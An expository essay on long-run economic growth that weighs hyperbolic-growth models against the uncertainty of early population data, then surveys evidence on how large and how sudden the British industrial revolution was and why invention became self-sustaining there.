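Taken literally, the fitted curve gives a gross world product of 500 trillion dollars in 2037 and more than 30 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible without making it nearly certain, but it was still nearly certain in the model. He concluded that the curve's infinity is better evidence about the system's stability than about what will happen in 2047.

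If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate and one starts 10 percent larger, it stays 10 percent larger forever. Under hyperbolic growth, the larger economy also grows faster, so the gap widens. If the smaller economy would take 2,000 years to become infinite, the larger would take about 1,820, and by then the smaller would have grown only elevenfold. Small differences, including those caused by factors the model leaves out, therefore have enormous effects later.

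Roodman added natural resources, one of the factors he had omitted, to a related model without random shocks. Sunlight slowly renews the resources and production uses them up. Output still takes off, but then it depletes the resources and collapses. Such an economy can follow the accelerating pattern for thousands of years before it crashes. The simulation does not show that a crash is likely, because it leaves out people's ability to respond to scarcity by changing what they use.

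Roodman therefore treats the infinity as a warning that output might shoot up, plunge, or do one and then the other. This is a reasonable interpretation of the mathematics, but the warning applies only if B is above zero. Whether we can conclude that it is depends on how reliable the early figures are.

### Where the early figures come from

McEvedy and Jones were open about how uncertain their work was. Roodman quotes them as saying that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Their estimates after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had to rely on archaeology and anthropology.

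In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, as far as he could tell, to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If so, the seven data points for those millennia are not independent evidence, and neither regressions nor simulations can make them more informative. Kremer's argument about random mistakes doesn't help either, because one author's guesses about a whole period may all be wrong in the same direction.

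The other weak point is the estimate for the year 1. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore grew 42.5-fold in the first 10,000 years and 2.5-fold in the next 1,500. The average growth rate, calculated as the natural logarithm of the growth factor divided by the number of years, was 0.037 percent a year in the first period (3.75/10,000) and 0.061 percent in the second (0.92/1,500). The growth rate appears to have risen by about two thirds.

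The table shows what happens if the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the other two are correct.

| True population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1500 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% | more than doubles |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% | rises by about two thirds |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | falls by almost a fifth |

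The error changes the later growth rate much more than the earlier one, because it is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000. A true population of about 231 million, 36 percent above Kremer's figure, would make growth equally fast in both periods. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel, accepted that real errors could easily be larger than 1.5-fold. He agreed that this removes one of the data points for steady acceleration.

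### Archaeological and genetic evidence

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in newer archaeological data, which he believed economists had not yet analysed. Some of this data is based on radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists can use the number of dated finds from a period as a rough measure of population, assuming that more people leave behind more charcoal, bones and other datable remains.

Radiocarbon series for individual regions often show a burst of fast growth between 10,000 BC and the year 1. Researchers usually link the burst to the start of intensive farming in the region. Garfinkel concluded that the best-founded data were at least weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, and that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. But he said that, overall, there was significant ignorance about premodern growth.

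Christiano did not trust radiocarbon data to show changes in growth while people were also changing how they lived. For example, a band that settles down and starts to farm may leave many more hearths and houses than before, even if its population stays the same, so the start of farming would look like a population boom. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that these series are nearly useless for choosing between the two theories.

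Even if the regional bursts are real, we can't infer from them how world population grew. Farming began at different times in different places, so many local bursts could add up to a fairly smooth increase. A burst in one large region could also look like a sudden worldwide increase.

Genetic evidence reaches further back but is even less detailed. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series with newer ones that relied partly on genetics. They put the population at about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC. The study he took them from could not rule out steady exponential growth from two million years ago until 10,000 BC. That result is compatible with the constant growth rate of his hunting mode, but it is weak evidence for it. Kremer had used an older estimate of 125,000 people for one million years ago, a quarter of Hanson's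 figure for roughly the same time.

### Continuous acceleration or a few transitions

Christiano objected mainly that the rival theory has too many adjustable parts. Someone who fits three exponential modes can choose the growth rate, timing and size of each, so the model will usually fit the data better than a single accelerating curve even if the curve is right. Hanson's best models needed eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbolic curve needs two or three, so the difference between errors of 1.8 and 10 percent is less impressive than it looks. Christiano added that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously because of the kind of historical guesswork Garfinkel had criticised.

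He also pointed to the data after 1500, which are better than the earlier ones and which he thought three exponentials fitted terribly. His earlier post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, based on De Long's estimates:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
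| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The time the economy took to double shortened gradually over about four centuries. If growth had switched suddenly from the farming rate to the industrial rate, there should be almost no periods when doubling took 200 or 100 years.

Garfinkel answered that a transition need not be sudden. If several things changed over a few hundred years, and at different times in different countries, growth in the world total would also speed up gradually. He noted that the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas after 1500 was a one-off event that probably raised population. He thought the data remained poor even then, since estimates of China's population in the 1970s still differed by as much as 15 percent.

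Christiano's objection works well against an abrupt switch, which the doubling times do seem to exclude, but less well against a transition that lasted for centuries. However, a theory that lets the transition last as long as needed to fit the data is very hard to refute. If the transition was that slow, the two positions predict almost the same curve after 1500 and differ mainly about the period before it, for which the data are worst.

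Roodman replied that the question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is exactly 1. One of Garfinkel's own results leaves that question open. When he fitted population data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both exponential growth (B = 0) and acceleration (for example, B = 0.3). Garfinkel didn't put much weight on the result because he considered the underlying figures unreliable.

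Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He thought it plausible that these episodes are all in the past, and his test of surprising values had pointed to one in the nineteenth century. But he lacked a simple theory that would produce such episodes in the way that Kremer's model produces smooth acceleration. Hanson had suggested that a new mode of growth might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Either mechanism would make growth accelerate in steps and would still be a form of the feedback loop.

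The shape of past growth therefore matters less for predictions than the debate might suggest. Hanson believed that growth speeds up in steps, and he predicted an even faster economy for the next decade than Roodman's curve does. Garfinkel's one-off transition gives the least reason to expect another acceleration, because on this view industrialisation had causes that will not recur. Population and output data cannot confirm this view, because a one-off event looks the same as the latest in a series until the next one happens.

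### How much error the main result can survive

Population growth became much faster between 10,000 BC and 1950, whether or not the disputed figures are right. In the 1950s world population grew by about 1.8 percent a year. At that rate, two people would have become 2.5 billion, the population of 1950, in less than 1,200 years. Since people have existed for far longer, their numbers must have grown much more slowly for most of that time.

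In Kremer's series, world population grew by an average of 0.054 percent a year between 10,000 BC and 1950. If the estimate for 10,000 BC is ten times too low, the average falls to 0.035 percent, and if it is ten times too high, the average rises to 0.073 percent. Population growth in the 1950s was at least 25 times as fast as any of these averages. Output grew even faster because income per person was also rising.

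Such calculations cannot establish that growth accelerated smoothly before 1500, because a moderate error in one number could reverse the result. The claim that growth stayed constant for thousands of years and then jumped depends on the same number. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight forecasters should give such trends, and whether they should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. Better estimates for the years before 1500 would help historians describe the acceleration, but they need evidence about what people invented, and how they came to invent it, to explain it.

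## How large and how sudden the industrial revolution was

How sudden the industrial revolution was depends on whether one means technology, output or human welfare. Economic historians know far more about England than about the world as a whole, with series for English wages and population that go back to the thirteenth century. These series show several changes rather than a single sudden one. English productivity started to grow around 1600, output per person grew gradually faster from the late eighteenth century, and wages lagged behind output for several decades. World averages of income and life expectancy rose mostly after 1850.

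### Why high wages need not mean better technology

The daily wage of an unskilled English building worker, adjusted for prices, rose by 161 percent between the 1270s and the 1440s. The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, and later plagues left the survivors with more land each, so an additional worker produced more and employers had to pay more. The rise in wages is therefore not evidence of rapid economic progress.

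Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used this effect to separate productivity from population. In their simplest model, the wage is

W = (1−α) · A · (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is total factor productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. (It belongs to land here, whereas in Kremer's equation α belonged to population.)

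They estimated α by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because English lords were trying to hold wages down, and a statute of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gave an α of 0.70. With that value, losing 32 percent of the population, their estimate for the Black Death, raises wages by about 31 percent even if technology doesn't improve.

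Any change in wages that population does not explain can be treated as a change in productivity. In 1630, England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages both rose above the old pattern, so productivity must have been growing.

### How fast productivity grew

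Bouscasse and colleagues estimated three versions of the model. The second adds capital, such as buildings and machines. The third, which they prefer, also lets land become less important after 1760.

| Version of the model | Growth per decade, 1250–1600 | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1810 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% (doubles in 180 years) | 19% (doubles in 40 years) |
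| With capital | 0% | 3% (230 years) | 16% (47 years) |
| With capital and less important land | 0% | 2% (350 years) | 5% (140 years) |

Income per person in rich countries now grows by roughly 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. In the preferred estimate, English productivity took four times as long to double even at the height of the industrial revolution.

The dates are less certain than they look in the table. The first change in growth could fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600 in every version, but in the simplest version there is only a 73 percent chance that the change had come by 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed the date of the second change, 1810, rather than estimating it. The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. In the preferred version, the plausible range for growth is 1 to 4 percent a decade before 1810 and 3 to 8 percent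 afterwards, so the ranges overlap. Steinsson, summarising an earlier draft, gave 3 percent after 1600 and 4 percent between 1760 and 1860, and called the acceleration minimal.

The finding that productivity in England did not grow before 1600 is consistent with Kremer's work. His population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply that productivity grew by about 0.4 percent a decade, a rate at which it would double in about 1,700 years. The English data are not precise enough to distinguish growth this slow from none.

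Productivity in this method includes the effects of better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology. The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, so if employers gradually lost the power to underpay people, this would look like productivity growth. The results also depend on how many days people worked. When Bouscasse and colleagues used estimates in which the working year became longer, they found productivity growth of 3 percent a decade before 1810 and 6 percent afterwards.

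Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. In the main alternative series, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Part of the gap comes from an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark later corrected the error, but his revised series still shows no lasting rise. The revised series fits poorly with Robert Allen's separate estimate that productivity in English farming rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850.

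### Coal and the falling importance of land

Most of the difference between growth of 16 percent and 5 percent a decade comes from the treatment of land. Before the steam engine, people got most of their power from muscles, and both workers and draught animals ate what the land produced. Firewood also required land for forests. In 1560, coal supplied 7 of the 65 petajoules of energy that England and Wales used in a year. By 1700 it supplied half of a larger total, and by 1850 it supplied 1,689 of 1,835 petajoules.

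Bouscasse and colleagues used rents to infer how the importance of land changed. The number of workers and the capital stock grew very fast after 1760. If land had stayed as important as before, landlords could have charged far higher rents, but rents rose only modestly. This implies that the exponent on land fell from 0.54 before the industrial revolution to 0.29 in 1860. Doubling both labour and capital on a fixed amount of land raises output by 38 percent with the earlier exponent and by 64 percent with the later one. The economy could therefore grow faster without faster measured productivity growth.

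This depends on accounting as much as on history, because coal-fired steam power was itself the result of inventions. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that one could count the change as productivity growth in a less detailed model. The 5 percent figure reasonably measures how much better people became at using a given mix of inputs, but it understates the contribution of new knowledge to growth.

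In the growth models discussed earlier, land's falling share also strengthens the feedback loop between knowledge and population, because a given improvement in technology supports more extra people. If the exponent on land equals the land share and twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, growth accelerates when the knowledge exponent φ is above about −0.9 with the old land share, or above about −2.4 with the new one.

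The English population responded slowly to changes in income. A doubling of income raised its growth rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, it took between 115 and 356 years to recover half of its loss, depending on how one counts working days. Kremer's simple model, in which population adjusts at once, therefore describes England badly. Wages could stay well above subsistence for centuries while productivity was growing. With the longer working year, steady productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually have doubled the wage even in the preindustrial economy.

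### What the national accounts show

Historians can also estimate output directly. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates crop output by multiplying the area under each crop by its yield, then subtracting seed and animal feed. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors, inventories of dead farmers' property and later farm accounts. The paper then adds livestock, industry and services. Some of these figures rest on assumptions, such as that housing and domestic service grew in line with population before 1700.

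By one estimate, output per person grew by 0.20 percent a year in England between 1270 and 1700 and by 0.48 percent a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870. At the later rate, output per person doubles in about 145 years. Growth before 1700 came mainly in two periods, during the Black Death crisis and in the second half of the seventeenth century, with a plateau from about 1450 to 1650. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives a rate of 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700. He argues that Britain overtook other economies more because its output seldom shrank than because it grew fast.

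Like the wage evidence, these accounts show a change in the seventeenth century and growth that was slow by modern standards during the industrial revolution. The two kinds of evidence differ on the earlier centuries. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per person in 1700 was about twice its 1270 level, with a larger population, and the later book by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) kept this estimate. In the wage data, England in 1630 was back where it had been in 1300.

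Changes in the number of days people worked may explain part of the disagreement. According to one estimate, people worked far fewer days a year after the Black Death and returned to the old level by the early seventeenth century. Daily wages fell between 1450 and 1600, but annual incomes need not have fallen, because people worked more days. If so, some of the long rise in income came from more work rather than better techniques. Historians still dispute how much the working year changed.

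The biggest revision to estimates of growth during the industrial revolution came in the 1980s and early 1990s, when Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the accepted rates. Earlier historians had relied on figures by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who had adjusted money incomes with an unsuitable price index. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) reports that total factor productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830 on the old figures, but by 0.19 percent on the new ones.

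Broadberry and colleagues largely confirmed the lower rates. Output per worker rose by 39 percent between 1780 and 1840 in Crafts and Harley's older estimates, and by 38 percent in the newer ones. The newer estimates show slightly slower output growth from 1800 to 1830.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts productivity growth between 1830 and 1860 at 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year. Averaged with the 0.19 percent for the preceding decades, this comes to a little under half a percent a year, close to the 5 percent a decade that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated mainly from wages and population. The two methods measure slightly different things, but their agreement makes a sudden jump in British productivity unlikely. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviews recent research and also concludes that growth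 accelerated gradually, without a take-off.

Growth could be slow in an age of famous inventions because the industries they transformed, like the new sectors in Hanson's model, were at first too small to affect the national total much. Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Productivity in industry as a whole grew faster than the revisions of the 1980s implied. Crafts notes in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* that Britain was already more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought. Fewer workers therefore moved into industry afterwards than they had assumed, so more of the growth in industrial output must have come from higher output per worker.

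### Why wages lagged behind output

In 1845, Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen later named the period of stagnant wages "Engels' Pause". By Allen's figures, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey presents them, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent.

Crafts used the newer national accounts to recalculate the comparison between output per worker and real earnings. He kept Allen's wage series, which is more pessimistic than others, so his result does not depend on choosing favourable wage data. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 16 percent and real earnings by 12 percent. The gap then widened, and by 1840 output per worker had risen 1.6 times as much as earnings since 1770, but by 1850 the gap was small again.

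Workers and employers also faced different prices. Competition and new machines made cotton cloth much cheaper, so a mill owner had to sell more cloth to pay the same wage. The worker spent that wage mostly on other things, such as food, whose prices did not fall as much. Wages divided by the prices of everything Britain produced kept up with output per worker over the first half of the nineteenth century.

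This changes who appears to have gained. Allen estimated that labour's share of national income fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860. Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60 percent. In Crafts's estimates, profits' share also rose, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

Faster population growth is the other part of the explanation. The growth rate rose from about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. The old economy could support growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 England had about 35 percent more people than that rate would have produced, which in earlier times would have lowered wages by about 25 percent. Wages instead rose by 12 percent, a good result by the standards of the past.

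Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the stagnation to population growth, but they date it differently. They use a wage series by Clark that falls slightly between 1730 and 1800 and rises sharply afterwards. Between 1780 and 1840, Clark's wages rise by 46.5 percent, more than output per worker, while a series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf rises by 35 percent. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these two series, but if either is right, wages hardly stagnated in the early nineteenth century.

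### Human welfare over three thousand years

The break looks much sharper in worldwide measures of how people live. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser charted six such measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. He took life expectancy and poverty figures from the economist Max Roser and income figures from De Long. For energy use and war-making capacity, he used estimates by the historian Ian Morris, who scored the most developed regions of the West and the East in each period. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity to represent technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly goods and passengers.

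| Measure | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | World | The early part is a line drawn to represent historians' rough view of 25 to 30 years |
| Income per person | World | De Long assumed that most people in early times lived near subsistence |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | World, from 1820 | The earlier part is again a line drawn by judgement |
| Energy use per person | Leading regions only | Probably exaggerates the rise for the world as a whole |
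| War-making capacity | Leading regions only | A relative score, and more destructive weapons need not make anyone better off |
| Share of people living in a democracy | World, from 1800 | Muehlhauser set all earlier years to zero |

All six measures bend upwards soon after 1800. Life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. Income per person stayed between 90 and 200 dollars (in 1990 prices) until 1800, then rose to about 300 dollars in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. None of the deadliest catastrophes on record had a comparable effect on these measures, including the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed almost 10 percent of the world's people.

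The long flat stretch before 1800 is weaker evidence than it looks, because for four of the measures it is based largely on assumptions. Muehlhauser also found no usable long-run data on happiness or on relationships and trust, so we can't tell whether these improved at the same time. But the later gains in health and income are too large to be explained by errors in the early figures. He is more doubtful about what caused them, and thinks it quite plausible that the industrial revolution was not the main cause.

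The break comes later in these figures than in the English productivity data, partly because most of them are world averages. Only about 1% of people lived in Great Britain in 1800, so even a doubling of British incomes would have raised the world average by a few percent at most. Life expectancy rose first in the early industrial countries and later in China and India, and average life expectancy worldwide more than doubled after 1900.

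How the charts are drawn also makes the break look more abrupt. On a linear scale, steady exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then very steep. If something doubles every 50 years, half of its final height comes from the last 50 years, wherever the chart ends. Income did grow faster after 1850 than before, so the scale doesn't explain the whole break, but it hides slower changes such as those in seventeenth-century England. The two centuries after 1800 span about eight generations, yet they look almost vertical on a chart of three thousand years.

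## Why invention became self-sustaining in Britain

Europeans had made important inventions for centuries before the industrial revolution. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular summary of the work behind that year's Nobel Prize in economics, gives heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press as examples, but describes growth in England and Sweden between 1300 and 1700 as almost indiscernible. This slightly understates growth in England, where Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per person roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700, but the growth came in spells that did not last.

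From the early nineteenth century, growth no longer died out. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the prize, thinks this is the real puzzle, because short bursts of invention had happened many times before. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) quotes his remark that the British wave "did not peter out like so many earlier waves of innovation".

### Knowing how and knowing why

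Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making or doing something, such as a recipe or a technical drawing. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature that explain why the instructions work. In brewing, knowing how warm to keep the vat is prescriptive knowledge, and knowing what yeast does to sugar is propositional.

In Mokyr's account, craftsmen before the industrial revolution mostly knew that a technique worked but not why, and natural philosophers developed their theories with little reference to workshops. Someone who has only a recipe can vary it at random, but cannot tell which changes are promising or where else the idea might be useful. Inventors wasted years on perpetual motion machines and on making gold, which better theory would have ruled out. Not knowing why a technique worked also made it harder to persuade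 others to use it. In the nineteenth century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. The Nobel Prize summary suggests that his ideas might have had an impact sooner if he could have shown that handwashing killed dangerous bacteria.

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and results that others could reproduce. Their findings became more useful to people who made things. In turn, scientists had new machines to explain. The French engineer Sadi Carnot, for example, founded the study of thermodynamics in 1824 by asking how much work a steam engine could get out of heat.

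In the growth models discussed earlier, Mokyr's account corresponds to a rise in the knowledge exponent φ. φ is higher the more existing knowledge helps people choose which combinations of ideas to test, and explanations help with this much more than recipes do. If he is right, φ depends on how people organise what they know, so there is no reason to expect it to stay the same for thousands of years.

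Mokyr adds two conditions. First, someone has to be able to build an invention. Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter stayed on paper because no one could build it, but Britain had many skilled artisans and engineers. Second, society has to let new techniques replace old ones, although this hurts people who live by the old ones. He argues that the British Parliament gave privileged groups fewer chances to block change and let interest groups reach compromises. The workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s got little compromise, since Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, but their defeat fits the claim that opponents of new technology could not stop it.

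The other half of the prize went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a 1992 model of creative destruction, in which a firm does research to win a temporary monopoly and later loses it to another firm with a better product. The model explains why firms keep paying for research. But Aghion and Howitt assume that each innovation can improve on the previous one by the same proportion, so they take for granted much of what Mokyr wants to explain.

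### Steam, coal and iron

The development of the steam engine shows how such a feedback process could work. Coal mines fill with water as miners dig deeper, and in about 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump the water out. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, which raised the pump rods at the other end.

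Seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that air has weight and that a vacuum can exist, though historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. He certainly needed craftsmen. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) cites a 1744 account that he could not make proper valves for the pump until metalworkers near Birmingham helped him.

The engine wasted most of its heat because each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it again. It was still practical at coal mines, where plenty of small coal that was hard to sell served as cheap fuel. The engine in turn let miners reach deeper seams.

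It is less clear that pumping made coal cheaper for everyone else. Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution*, concluded that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, not because mining techniques improved. The engines may have done more to keep the price of coal from rising as miners exhausted the shallow seams than to lower it. For customers far from the pits, the price also depended heavily on transport. According to Kelly and colleagues, the cost of shipping coal by sea to London fell by about a quarter relative to the price of coal in Newcastle between the 1760s and the 1820s.

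The link from coal to iron is stronger. During the eighteenth century, ironmasters switched from smelting ore with charcoal, which is made from wood, to smelting it with coke, which is made from coal. Some used steam engines to work the bellows, but water wheels could do this too. Kelly and colleagues cite the historian Charles Hyde, who thought Britain would have had a substantial coke-smelting industry by 1790 even without steam engines.

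In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, realised that a steam engine would need much less coal if the steam condensed in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Builders of Newcomen engines sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water, but water would have cooled Watt's cylinder, so he needed one so round and smooth that the piston fitted closely without a water seal. The cylinder in his experimental engine of 1768 was flimsy and fitted badly, and the project stalled. In 1774 he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham.

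The solution came from gun-making. The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a method of boring cannon in 1774, and soon afterwards built a mill for boring engine cylinders. He supported the bar that carried the cutting tool at both ends, so the tool followed a straight line rather than the irregular surface of the casting. Boulton wrote that Wilkinson's cylinders, 50 inches across, were accurate to about the thickness of a shilling. In 1776, one of the first two commercial engines pumped water from a colliery, and the other blew air into Wilkinson's own furnaces.

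Watt's engine used about half as much coal as the best Newcomen engines, so it was worth using where coal was expensive. Engineers also continued to train in mines. Those who developed steam power after Watt, including Richard Trevithick and George Stephenson, had all started in mining, where people first used iron rails to move coal.

This sequence took more than sixty years from Newcomen's engine to Watt's. It illustrates the feedback process but does not test it, since a historian who looks back from a successful invention will always find a chain that leads to it. It also supports only part of Mokyr's theory. The best theoretical work on machines came from France, where Jean-Charles Borda analysed water wheels in 1767 and Gaspard de Prony published a better account of steam engines in 1790 than anything available in English, yet French manufacturers lagged behind. Kelly and colleagues,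 who include Mokyr, conclude that Britain's early advantage came from its skilled mechanics and that the formal science of engineering did not bring its full benefits until after 1850. Craft skill and practical experiment may therefore have driven the first decades of the industrial revolution, while science mattered more for keeping it going.

### Mechanical skill in English counties

If the supply of skilled craftsmen limited industrial growth, industry should have grown first where many of them already lived. Kelly and colleagues tested this by comparing the 41 counties of England. They had no good count of mechanics for the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census, which recorded age, occupation and place of birth. A mechanic in his sixties in 1851 had probably begun his apprenticeship around the late 1790s, so the number of such men born in a county roughly indicates how much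 mechanical skill the county had at that time.

This measure, together with farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets, accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. The textile share tended to be about 21 percent higher in counties with 10 percent more mechanics, and about 44 percent lower in counties with 10 percent higher wages. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics, and by 1851 West Yorkshire had taken its place. Literacy and the number of banks explained almost nothing. The published article, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), reaches the same conclusions.

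The mills may have created the mechanics, rather than the other way around. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, so by the 1790s textile firms had been hiring and training mechanics for two decades. Kelly and colleagues therefore looked for an earlier influence on the supply of skill, and chose the fees that watchmakers charged their apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Where many masters competed for apprentices, fees should have been low. Counties with low fees later had more mechanics. The part of mechanical skill that the fees predict was related to textile employment at least as strongly as mechanical skill overall, though this estimate is much less precise.

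This design shows that mechanical skill led to later textile jobs only if low fees were connected with those jobs solely through skill. But a county full of metal workshops probably also had merchants, customers and people used to working for wages outside farming. The result is better evidence than a simple correlation, but 41 counties are too few to separate all these influences.

Distance to coal also explained nothing in textiles once the researchers allowed for mechanical skill. But coal may have helped the textile industry indirectly, by increasing the number of people who could build its machines. Counties near coalfields had many more mechanics, because metalworkers needed cheap heat for forging and casting, and over generations they learned to control it. In metalworking, distance to coal was a strong predictor and the measure of mechanical skill added nothing.

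Skill and industry influenced each other. Textile firms needed so many cast-iron parts that Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool making in the 1820s, and it later built locomotives. Earlier, in 1740, the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman had invented a process for making high-quality steel. Toolmakers used this steel to make better files and lathes, which mechanics then used to make more accurate machine parts.

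Most of the people involved were not famous. *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) uses information on 759 mechanics and engineers and argues that Britain's advantage lay in craftsmen who could adapt and improve other people's inventions. More than half of them belonged to scientific societies or published accounts of their work, which suggests that practical and theoretical knowledge were connected. But men who did either were also more likely to leave enough of a record to be included in the sample. Most mechanics learned their trade by apprenticeship, which Mokyr (2021) calls the chief source of technical skill at the time. English guilds were weak, so growing trades could take on extra apprentices quickly.

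### The first professional inventors

The way people invented also changed. Hanlon traced this using British patents from 1700 to 1849, matching 11,243 patents by hand to 8,328 inventors and recording how each described his occupation. Hardly any called themselves engineers before 1760. Engineers contributed to about 10 percent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 percent by the 1840s and almost 30 percent by the 1860s, and no other occupation grew in this way.

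Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each, compared with 1.52 for all inventors. They worked in a wider range of technologies and more often had a co-inventor. Their patents also seem to have been more valuable. From the 1850s, keeping a patent in force beyond three years cost £50, more than an average worker earned in a year, and owners renewed only 18 percent of patents. Patents with an engineer among the inventors were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be renewed than patents by people who were neither engineers nor manufacturers.

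The most talented inventors may simply have adopted the new title of engineer. Hanlon addressed this possibility by following individuals over time. Joseph Bramah, who had trained as a carpenter, appears in the patent records as a cabinet maker in 1778 and later as an engine maker. In 1795 he patented a hydraulic press, listed as an engineer. He took out eleven more patents under that title, for inventions including a planing machine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen.

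The output of all inventors who changed their title in this way rose by about 0.25 patents a year, compared with an average of 0.32. Part of this increase is an artefact, because a man could enter the records as an engineer only by taking out a patent, so his first year as an engineer always includes at least one patent. Without that year the increase is 0.07, which is probably too low. The comparison rules out fixed differences in talent, but inventors may have begun to call themselves engineers when their careers were already going well, so it does not prove that the profession made them more productive.

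The change matters for the feedback loop because a full-time inventor needs enough customers. People built harbours and bridges before 1760, but not enough of them to keep a body of trained engineers in work. As the economy grew, more men could make a living from design and invention, gain experience on one project after another and train successors. Aiyar and colleagues argued similarly that specialised crafts survive only where enough people will pay for them.

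Jones's simulation does not explain why the rewards for inventors grew. The patents Hanlon studied also help to fill this gap, because the rise of engineering shows one way in which more people came to spend their time on invention. Hanlon found no comparable rise in French patents from 1791 to 1843, and many of the engineers who did patent in France were British.

### Readers of the *Encyclopédie*

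In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) estimated how many people in each of 193 French cities took a serious interest in scientific and technical knowledge. They used a publisher's list of where subscribers had bought one edition of the *Encyclopédie*. Edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, the *Encyclopédie* was the best-known collection of such knowledge of its time.

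Cities with subscribers typically grew by about 67 percent between 1750 and 1850, and cities without them by about 30 percent. Since large cities are more likely to have at least one subscriber, Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size and location. Those with subscribers still grew roughly 16 to 28 percent more. Between 1700 and 1750, before France began to industrialise, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

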